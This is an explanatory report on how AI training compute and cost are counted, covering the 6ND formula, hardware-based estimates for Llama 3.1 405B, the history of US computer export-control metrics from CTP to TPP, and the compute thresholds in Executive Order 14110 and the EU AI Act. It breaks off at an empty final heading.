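# Keeping AI compute and cost accounting standards valid as hardware and algorithms change

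## What is counted, and why the counts go out of date

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, governments and legislators in the United States and the European Union have used it to identify models whose developers have special duties, such as notifying a public authority, testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the model against theft. These rules set a compute threshold, which is the number of operations above which a duty or a legal presumption applies. Other rules use a model's development cost instead. In both cases, somebody must decide what to count, and the answer depends on chips and training methods that engineers keep changing.

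A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. A language model is trained on text, which software splits into tokens, pieces a few characters long. The model predicts the next token, and the computer calculates how wrong the prediction was (the loss) and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers first do this with trillions of tokens of general text, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they use far less material to make the model follow instructions and to improve particular skills.

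### FLOP and FLOP/s

Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one multiplication or one addition. Computers store floating-point numbers roughly as in scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. The number format specifies how many bits there are and how they are divided between the two. FP32 has 32 bits, BF16 has 16, FP8 has eight and FP4 has four.

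FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the sort used for training. At its nominal 312 trillion FLOP/s, one A100 running for a week would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Papers use the abbreviation loosely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) uses "FLOPs" for the total that went into a model and "TFLOPs" for a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, so readers have to work out from context which quantity is meant.

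### Why legislators count operations

Heim and Koessler's case for training compute is largely practical. A developer can estimate it before training begins, because the model's size and the amount of data are part of the plan. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. Chip costs rise with training compute, so a high threshold does not affect small firms and universities. A model's abilities also tend to rise with training compute, and the other advantages would matter little if they didn't.

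The evidence on ability begins with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). It reports that the loss of language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters fell as a power of the compute, with an exponent of about −0.05 when the compute was divided optimally between model size and data, so every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Loss measures only the error in predicting text, which nobody regulates. The Llama Team used models trained with at most 10²² FLOP, together with an older family of models, to forecast how a model with 3,800 times that much compute would score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of science questions. Their forecast was only slightly too low.

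*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC), concludes that compute predicts performance aggregated over many tasks, though only weakly once post-training is involved. It does not reliably predict performance on any one task. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They therefore want regulators to use thresholds as a first filter and then examine the model itself. A rough correlation may be enough for a first filter, provided that it lasts.

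### Counting from the design of the model

The parameter-based estimate starts from the model's design. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies an incoming value and the computer adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for every token in the forward pass, the calculation that ends in a prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes two matrix multiplications of the same size. One carries the error back to the preceding layer of the model, and the other yields the correction to the parameters themselves, for four more operations. Kaplan and colleagues thus arrived at six operations per parameter per token, or

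C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Frozen parameters confirm the reasoning. When developers train one part of a model and leave the rest unchanged, each frozen parameter costs four operations instead of six, as Erben and colleagues note, because the computer no longer has to calculate a correction for it.

In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N means the active parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), already has a column for them in its table of training compute. T5, an older model with one half for reading and another for writing, puts each token through half of its parameters, so the multiplier on its total parameter count falls from six to three. With 60 million parameters and a trillion tokens, that gives 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts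 models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, are the more common case today. *UberWeb* (2026) still calls 6ND the standard approximation and takes N as the active parameters for such models.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether to count the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's group left them out of N, while the other leading study of the subject, known as Chinchilla, included them. The choice hardly matters in a very large model, but in the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, one such table holds about half a billion of them, over 6% of the total.

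The short formula also leaves out part of attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a text to one another. This part multiplies tokens with tokens, which takes operations but no parameters, and the work per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan's group left it out because their texts were short (1,024 tokens) relative to the width of their models. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) counts it as 6 × d × L × S operations per token, for a model of width d with L layers and texts of S tokens.

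Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the short formula because Meta disclosed so much about the model. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Meta reports. Erben and colleagues report a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 7% higher, which allows for texts of about 8,000 tokens in most of the training and 131,000 in about 5% of it. They regard the short formula as good enough in most cases.

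Even a detailed count depends on conventions. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that Meta used, publishes a formula for Llama 3.1 405B that gives 2.65 × 10¹² operations per token, or 4.1 × 10²⁵ for the whole run. The formula counts two multiplications in its attention term, while *From Bytes to Ideas* counts only the one it treats as dominant, so the term's coefficient is 12 instead of 6. This choice changes the model's total by about 4%. Developers can calculate from a model's full configuration instead of using the short formula, as *Apertus* (2025) does to get 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 70-billion-parameter model.

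### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate requires no knowledge of the model:

C ≈ chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum for the number format in use. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the usual range for language models. The chips fall short of the maximum because they spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory, or for one calculation to finish before the next can start.

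Microsoft Azure's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which gives training figures for the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, and the Llama Team reports utilisation between 38 and 43%. Multiplying chip time, peak speed and utilisation gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 41% utilisation, and between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ across the reported range.

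| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | Inputs | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula (6ND) | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Detailed count, Erben and colleagues | as above, plus text lengths | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Detailed count, NVIDIA's formula | 2.65 × 10¹² operations per token | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware-based | 30.84 million chip-hours, 989 trillion FLOP/s, 41% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

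Some of the gap between the top and bottom rows is probably due to what the chip-hours include. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta reports for its main configuration, 16,384 chips would perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 67 days. The recorded chip-hours equal 78 days on the same number of chips. The extra 11 days could include restarts, tests and post-training.

Utilisation is hard to check independently. Under NVIDIA's instructions, it is the number of operations that the model's design implies for one training step, divided by the step's duration, the number of chips and their peak speed. Multiplying that utilisation by chips, time and peak speed therefore reproduces much of the parameter-based estimate. An auditor who accepts the developer's utilisation figure has checked little beyond the chip-hours, but one who guesses from the usual range instead can be wrong by a factor of three.

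### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, had enough published detail to calculate both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and correlated closely (R² of 0.897). They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which in the average case is 1.18 times the lower estimate. Their annex uses the harmonic mean instead, which gives nearly the same result, but a legal text would have to specify the correct one. All 23 models came from developers who had disclosed a good deal, so the comparison gives little indication of how closely the methods would agree for developers who disclose less.

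Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standardised way to measure training compute, but they do not think the details are critical, because the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a difference between methods of a factor of 1.4 equals three months' growth. This argument is persuasive for a regulator who watches the whole field, but much less so for a developer whose model is near a legal threshold. If a model comes out at 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by one method and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the other, its legal status depends on the method used, because the EU's threshold is 10²⁵.

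### Three ways in which a standard ages

Better bookkeeping could settle most of these disagreements. It would not stop a threshold from drifting away from its purpose as the technology changes.

Counts go out of date partly because the operation being counted changes. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8, which uses half as many bits per number. When NVIDIA timed Llama 3.1 405B on 576 of these chips, a training step took 17.5 seconds in BF16 and 11 in FP8, for the same number of operations. A legislator who wrote "floating-point operations" into a statute may never have considered whether an operation on eight-bit numbers should count as much as one on sixteen-bit numbers. An auditor who estimates operations from the chip's peak speed could also use the BF16 figure for an FP8 run and miss half the operations. With structured sparsity, a chip can skip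 zeros that follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every four values, and a standard has to specify whether the skipped operations count.

What counts as part of a model's training also changes. Developers now train models on synthetic data, which other models generate, and use distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The Llama Team used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. By the short formula, the 8-billion-parameter model took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to pre-train, less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. A rule that counted the larger model's training compute towards the smaller model's total would raise that total more than fiftyfold and put it above the EU threshold, although the amount of computation performed would be the same. The EU's AI Act uses the term cumulative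 training compute for the sum over all the activities that count towards a model, but it is hard to decide which activities those are.

Better algorithms also change how much capability a model gains from each operation, so a correct count of operations can still mislead. For Llama 3, Meta adopted a new token vocabulary that raised the average length of a token of English text from 3.17 characters to 3.94, so the same compute covered 24% more text. The formula 6ND doesn't reflect this improvement because it counts tokens. Algorithmic efficiency is the general term for how little training compute a given level of performance requires. Effective compute is meant to account for gains in efficiency by multiplying a model's training compute by the improvement since a reference date.

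The right response to this drift depends on what the threshold is for. A fixed-capability threshold, meant to keep covering models of the same ability, has to fall as algorithms improve, while a frontier-relative threshold, meant to cover only the largest models of the day, has to rise as developers spend more. A threshold that nobody adjusts will eventually miss small models with abilities that once took a very large training run, and cover large models that have become ordinary.

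Development cost goes out of date in the same three ways. On NVIDIA's timings, training on a trillion tokens with 576 chips takes 98 days in BF16 and 62 in FP8, so the rent for the same number of operations falls by more than a third. The boundary is at least as uncertain, since a developer might or might not include failed experiments, salaries, data and the price of another model's outputs. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model on the same budget. Prices also change. Epoch AI, whose estimate Erben and colleagues cite, finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by around 30% a year, so a fixed sum buys twice as many operations after about two and a half years. The 30.84 million chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B would cost $62 million at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour and $123 million at $4. A developer that owns its chips pays no hourly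 rent and must choose a depreciation rate before it can state a cost.

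## 1991–2025: how export controls redefined computing power

Export controls provide the longest record of a legal measure of computing power and its revisions. The United States restricts exports of fast computers because buyers could use them for military purposes, including developing weapons of mass destruction. From 1991 its regulations defined "fast" with a formula, but computer designers kept changing the hardware it measured. Officials raised the formula's limits, rewrote the instructions for calculating it, replaced it in 2006 and wrote another for AI chips in 2022. In January 2025 they added a rule that counted the operations used to train a model.

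### Composite Theoretical Performance

Between August 1991 and April 2006, American exporters had to calculate a computer's Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The full method appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The exporter first works out the rate at which each computing element, typically an arithmetic unit, performs operations. The second step multiplies that rate by a weight for word length, the number of bits in each number:

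L = 1/3 + WL/96

where L is the weight and WL the word length. An operation on 64-bit numbers has a weight of 1, one on 32-bit numbers two thirds, one on 16-bit numbers a half and one on 8-bit numbers five twelfths. If an element could work at several lengths, the exporter had to use the one with the highest result.

The third step combined the elements, counting the fastest in full and the others at a reduced weight. If the elements shared a memory, each of the others counted for 75%. If they didn't, the weight was 75% up to the 32nd element, 60% up to the 64th, 45% up to the 256th and 30% after that, with a further reduction for slow connections. A thousand identical processors with fast connections but no shared memory therefore scored 353 times as much as one. This step applied only to specially designed hardware. Machines on an ordinary office network were rated individually.

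### Limits that followed the market

In February 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, and the United States was still negotiating to raise it to 2,000. The same rule revised the instructions for calculating CTP. The bureau noted that this could change the control status of certain computers, so a machine could gain or lose supercomputer status because of a revised technical note.

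From January 1996, the limits depended on the buyer's country. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report to the Senate by Congress's audit office, describes four tiers of countries, the third of which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers in that tier could receive computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers needed one above 2,000 MTOPS.

The administration chose 7,000 MTOPS because it expected computers of that speed to be widely available within two years and had found a significant number of strategic applications at 10,000 MTOPS and above. It meant the limit to fall between speeds that could no longer be controlled and speeds that mattered for security. That gap soon closed. In March 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set the civilian limit at 20,000 MTOPS, twice the level at which the administration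 had found those applications. The limit rose to 28,000 that August and 85,000 in January 2001, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) raised it to 190,000 from March 2002. Over the six years it doubled about every 15 months.

The limit was originally related in some way to what a computer could do for a weapons designer. Each increase was a reasonable response to the market, since there is little point in requiring an export license for a machine that anyone can buy elsewhere. But an application that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1996 presumably needed no more in 2002. Together, the increases turned something like a fixed-capability threshold into one that followed what was on the market, apparently without anyone deciding to make that change.

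Congress had tried to force that decision with a 1998 defence act. The act required the President to justify each change to the control threshold for the more sensitive countries by reporting on foreign availability, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and the consequences for national security. GAO counted five revisions between 1993 and August 2000. It found the two reports from 2000 inadequate because they covered only selected military uses and assessed the availability of single computers, ignoring what people could build by connecting them.

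### Clusters and ordinary processors

A buyer who could not import a fast computer could build a cluster from slower machines that needed no export licence. GAO reported that clusters made of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, and included a photograph of one at an Indian research centre. It quoted a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis warning that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid basis for licensing. A Commerce Department advisory committee examined three other measures, but none would have solved the problem. Probably no formula could have, because the controls applied to individual machines and buyers assembled the clusters after the sale.

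Clusters were an imperfect substitute, though. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that operating a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the justification for raising the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO observed that the President's report had not mentioned that countries of concern would now be able to buy computers they had had difficulty building themselves. The old limit therefore still had some effect when the government raised it.

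The multimedia instructions added to cheap microprocessors also distorted the scores. These instructions use one wide arithmetic unit to process several short numbers at once. If a processor can perform either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations of the same kind in the same time, the four short operations score twice as much in total, because each has half the weight of the long one. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that this overstated scientific capability by up to a factor of two. Vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole array of numbers and which the government considered the most important for national security, scored too low by comparison.

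### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), took effect on 24 April 2006:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion adjusted operations per second. Each weight represents the share of theoretical peak that its kind of machine delivered on the applications that concerned the government, though the bureau called 0.3 a rough approximation.

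The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates scores for several machines. An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 billion cycles per second performs two 64-bit operations per cycle, which gives 0.0052 teraflops, or 0.00156 weighted teraflops (WT). A server with four of these processors scores 0.00624 WT. A cluster of any number of these servers on an Ethernet network gets the same score, because only the fastest server counts. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors of the same speed, connected by Cray's own network, scores 1.6 WT, more than double the new limit of 0.75 WT.

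With APP, the bureau thus gave up on controlling clusters. It explained that the limit took account of the capacity of existing Chinese clusters, and that controls would concentrate on vector machines and proprietary systems, which a government could still hope to control. For that narrower aim, the new formula was a clear improvement. It eliminated the inflation from short operations and ranked vector machines higher. Exporters could usually calculate APP from published specifications, whereas CTP had sometimes required confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the answer.

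Changing the formula took years. People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999, but the Defense and Energy departments did not complete their assessment until 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 40 states coordinated their export controls, agreed to the new formula in December 2005. Setting a new limit required only an announcement, a report to Congress and a waiting period, which may be why the government raised the CTP limits so often before it changed the formula.

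The bureau also had to convert dozens of other figures in the regulations to the new unit. For limits without an international equivalent, it looked for a chip whose CTP matched the old figure, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. The lowest limit, 6 MTOPS, corresponded to an Intel 386 and became 0.00001 WT. Because chips differ in how much 64-bit arithmetic they do, no single conversion factor existed, and some conversions reversed the old order. In the table of April 2006, a limit of 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT and one of 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT. The bureau later published three sets of corrections, ending with *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007).

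During the conversion, officials also found a forgotten threshold. The regulations exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress about licences for certain buyers in states that supported terrorism. This made sense while national security controls started at 260 MTOPS, but that starting point rose to 2,000 in 1998, and the exemption no longer applied to any computer. It stayed in the regulations for eight more years. CTP also remained in use after 2006 because the controls on microprocessors still referred to it, so chip exporters and computer exporters now used different measures.

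GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification for the 0.75 WT limit, like earlier justifications, did not fully address the requirements of the 1998 act. The new limit probably affected few exporters, since the bureau expected applications for high-performance computers to fall by only six over six months, or about 90%.

### Total Processing Performance

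Under APP, a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has a rate of zero, as does any computer made of such processors. A chip that handles both 64-bit and shorter numbers is rated only on its 64-bit operations. But neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, and developers train them mostly with 16-bit and, more recently, 8-bit numbers. Officials had excluded these shorter operations in 2006 because they exaggerated the power of home computers, but they now mattered most for AI. No change to the 0.75 WT limit could have brought AI chips under control without also catching many ordinary machines.

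The chip controls of October 2022 measured a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each operation. They also defined a supercomputer, in wording that KPMG reproduces, as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops). This definition counts two 32-bit operations as equal to one 64-bit operation. It also sets a system's boundary by volume, so a cluster within that space counts as one system regardless of the network connecting it.

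In October 2023 the export controls switched to measuring chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. If a chip supports several formats, the highest product counts. The speed must be the one for dense matrices, where the chip multiplies every value. Counting structured sparsity would double the nominal speed, and therefore the score, even if the buyer never used the feature.

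The H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying each rate, in trillions, by its bit length gives 15,824 and 15,832. Both are more than three times the main limit of 4,800, and the choice of format makes no practical difference. Under CTP's word-length weights, the same chip would score two thirds more at 8 bits than at 16. The two weightings differ only in the CTP formula's constant of one third, which gave short operations more weight than their length justified.

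| Weight of one operation, with 64 bits as 1 | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations gives the same score at each length only if halving the length doubles the speed. Making an 8-bit unit more than twice as fast as a 16-bit one raises the chip's score, which is arguably right because the chip does more work per second. The laws that count training operations do not weight them by bit length. Whether they should is a harder question, because a training total has to add together operations of different lengths.

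### Chips designed around the limits

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the rule by lowering the connection speed, without slowing the arithmetic. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, NVIDIA designed its chips for China to stay below the connection-speed limit.

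The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old parameters with two simplified paragraphs. As the National Law Review describes, the connection speed disappeared and a test of performance density took its place. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Cutting a large chip into two small ones halves the TPP of each but leaves the density unchanged, so dividing a product no longer helps. The limits also overlap:

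| Control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| First paragraph | 4,800 or more | any |
| First paragraph | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second paragraph | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Second paragraph | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The bureau, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, said it went below 4,800 because chips under the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 would previously have narrowly escaped the controls. Under the new rules, it would need an area of more than 2,900 square millimetres to get below a density of 1.6, about three and a half times the area at which a chip with a TPP of 4,800 has a density of 5.92. Designers could still avoid the controls at lower TPPs. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 750 square millimetres meets none of the four conditions, and because the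 connection test was gone, its maker could link it to other chips at any speed.

Wider limits also catch more products that raise little concern. CSET notes that the new criteria covered high-performing gaming chips and lower-performing data-centre chips as well as those needed for the most advanced models. The rule therefore also depends on whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres, which concerns the seller's intentions and can't be determined from the chip's specifications.

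Of the methods officials have tried since 1991, weighting by bit length has probably held up best, because the rule needs no amendment when a manufacturer introduces a shorter number format. Overlapping limits also worked against the particular redesign that prompted them, but only after a delay. For the 13 months that the October 2022 controls remained in force, until 16 November 2023, they did not cover chips with slow enough connections. Raising a limit was the quickest method but the least informative, because each increase let officials put off deciding what the limit was for.

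### The AI Diffusion Rule

All these formulas rate the speed of a machine, which the manufacturer knows before the sale. A training total also depends on how the buyer uses the machine. The 16,384 chips that could pre-train Llama 3.1 405B in 67 days would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after 177 days at the same speed, with no change in their rating. An export officer can check TPP against a data sheet, but checking a training total requires records of what the machines did, usually from the developer.

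The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, used both kinds of measure. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and another for the non-public weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced models. The rule set the threshold for weights at 10²⁶ training operations, counting both pre-training and later training such as fine-tuning. It thus extended export controls from equipment to the product of a computation, which a company can send abroad as a file.

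The control did not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or to closed models less powerful than the strongest open one. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the limit, would have stopped needing a licence once someone released a more powerful open-weight model. In January 2025 the second exemption made little difference to closed models similar in size to Llama 3.1 405B, because that open model had used less than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and they were below the limit anyway.

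The reasoning resembles that of the 1990s, when the government raised the limit once foreign buyers could get comparable computers elsewhere. But the open-weight exemption would have adjusted automatically, so the President would not have had to announce a new figure, and a forgotten one could not have stayed in the text for eight years. However, any developer in the world could have loosened an American security control by publishing a strong enough model, even though a model can still be harmful once it is available.

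Somebody would also have had to decide which open model was the strongest. Better algorithms would have distorted a comparison based on training compute. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged that performance might keep improving as developers increased the efficiency of their models as well as their scale. To compare models by ability, the bureau would have needed tests that developers and foreign governments accepted, and it could have used a count of operations only to choose which models to test. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The department rescinded the rule that month, before anyone had to make the comparison.

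## 2023–2024: counts of operations enter AI law

In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI safety set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure the AI Diffusion Rule later used. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10²⁵. Both used the total number of operations to decide which developers had extra duties, but they left out most of the rules for counting those operations. By the summer of 2024, researchers were debating whether any fixed number could determine which developers should have those duties.

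### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. These were general models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report what they were training or planned to train, who possessed the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

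A company cannot know before training whether a model will meet that description. The order therefore instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", and to any model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences, with more than 10²³. These thresholds were temporary substitutes for a description of dangerous abilities, and the Commerce Department could replace them without a new order or an act of Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after less than 15 months.

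Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. The temporary definition covered machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Such a cluster performs 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, it would pass the biological-model threshold of 10²³ operations in 42 minutes.

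A theoretical maximum depends on the number format, which the order did not specify. A cluster of 60,000 H100 chips has a peak of 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in BF16 and 1.2 × 10²⁰ in FP8, so its owner could have argued that it was below the threshold while an official argued that it was above. The words "for training AI" don't determine the format, because developers train in both. The order also counted each data centre separately, so a company with two sites just under the threshold had no cluster to report, even if it trained a single model across both.

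### What naming integer operations settles

The order defined a floating-point operation as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, and an integer operation as one involving only whole numbers. Because it counted both, a developer could not have lowered the total by training with 8-bit integers instead of 8-bit floating-point numbers. Operations that mixed the two kinds of number also counted.

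The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write "operations" instead, which would remain valid if developers moved to another kind of arithmetic. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research laboratory of the model developer Cohere, warned that the Act could miss any model with quantised operations, meaning operations on shorter, less precise numbers. This overstates the gap, because some short formats, such as FP8 and FP4, are still floating-point. A developer who trains in BF16 and then converts the weights to integers has also already performed all the floating-point operations. The gap exists only for training done in integers, which was rare in 2024.

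Her objection to the American wording is stronger. The order counted a 4-bit integer operation the same as a 64-bit floating-point operation, although, as Hooker points out, lower precision can considerably reduce a model's performance. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's export controls had multiplied a chip's speed by the bit length of each operation. The order put the same department in charge of the training threshold but included no such weighting.

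The word "assignment" also makes the definition ambiguous. An assignment stores a value, and the usual estimates of training compute don't count it. The definition permits counting it, though probably nobody intended that. If each pair of one multiplication and one addition in a training run came with one assignment, a literal reader would count three operations where the formula 6ND counts two, and a run of 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would count as 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations.

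### The lower figure for biology

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, and problems with it appeared almost immediately. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein sequence model, exceeded it by a factor of six and that many others were within a factor of ten of it, with no clear difference in risk from earlier models.

The word "primarily" also made the lower threshold easy to avoid. If it meant more than half of the training data, a developer could add an equal amount of ordinary text and qualify for the general threshold. By the formula 6ND, this doubles the training compute but raises the threshold a thousandfold. Hooker names two models, Galactica-120B and a protein version of Llama, that could work with biological sequences even though most of their training data was something else.

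Heim and Koessler defend this figure with little conviction. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a large number of laboratories could reach a threshold set for them. Data quality matters more, and there is little research on how the abilities of such tools grow with compute. The main argument for counting operations is therefore much weaker for these tools than for language models.

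### The AI Act's presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

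Heim and Koessler explain that a developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent. It considers criteria in an annex, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the data, and the number of users. A model with more than 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

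Under this arrangement, when two estimation methods put a model on opposite sides of 10²⁵ FLOP, the choice of method decides who must make the case. The developer must argue for excluding the model if the higher estimate is used, whereas the Commission must find a reason to include it if the lower one is used. This difference is considerable for a developer with a two-week deadline.

The Act's fixed threshold may also stop matching its definition, which refers to the "most advanced" models. That group changes every year, and Heim and Koessler read the phrase that way, since the legislators would otherwise have given a date. In July 2024 the threshold still matched the definition fairly well. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10²⁵, and outsiders estimated that a few more had, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. No developer had officially reported a model above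 the American figure. To keep the threshold in line with the definition, the Commission would have to use its power to amend the threshold under Article 51(3).

### Which activities Recital 111 counts

The article uses the word "cumulative" without listing what to add up. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that help interpret the law, includes computation used for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

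Generating synthetic data can account for a large part of the total computation. If a teacher model with 405 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, it performs 8.1 × 10²³ operations. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on those tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² operations, about a seventeenth as many. The recital counts the generation toward the student's total but does not mention the much larger amount of computation used to train the teacher. It also does not specify how to divide the computation when the same data is used for several models.

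The test of purpose also leaves some cases unclear. Safety training may teach a model to refuse certain requests, which is not obviously an enhancement of its capabilities. A failed experiment may have improved the final model by showing the developer what to avoid. "Prior to deployment" is hard to apply when a company releases a model and then it or someone else continues training it. Hooker notes that developers often start from a model that another company has published, so the records needed for a full count may be held by several firms. The Commission answered some of these questions in its 2025 guidelines.

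Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that scaling research relates a model's ability to its pre-training compute, and that other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so each version would need a new count. Fine-tuning also adds little, usually about 1% of pre-training compute. The largest share they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%. This last argument holds only if the share stays small. If a developer used as many operations after pre-training as during it, counting only pre-training would miss half the total.

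But the recital doesn't solve this problem either. Adding post-training operations to the count may raise the total by 1%, which leaves almost all of the improvement from post-training unmeasured.

### What neither text fixed

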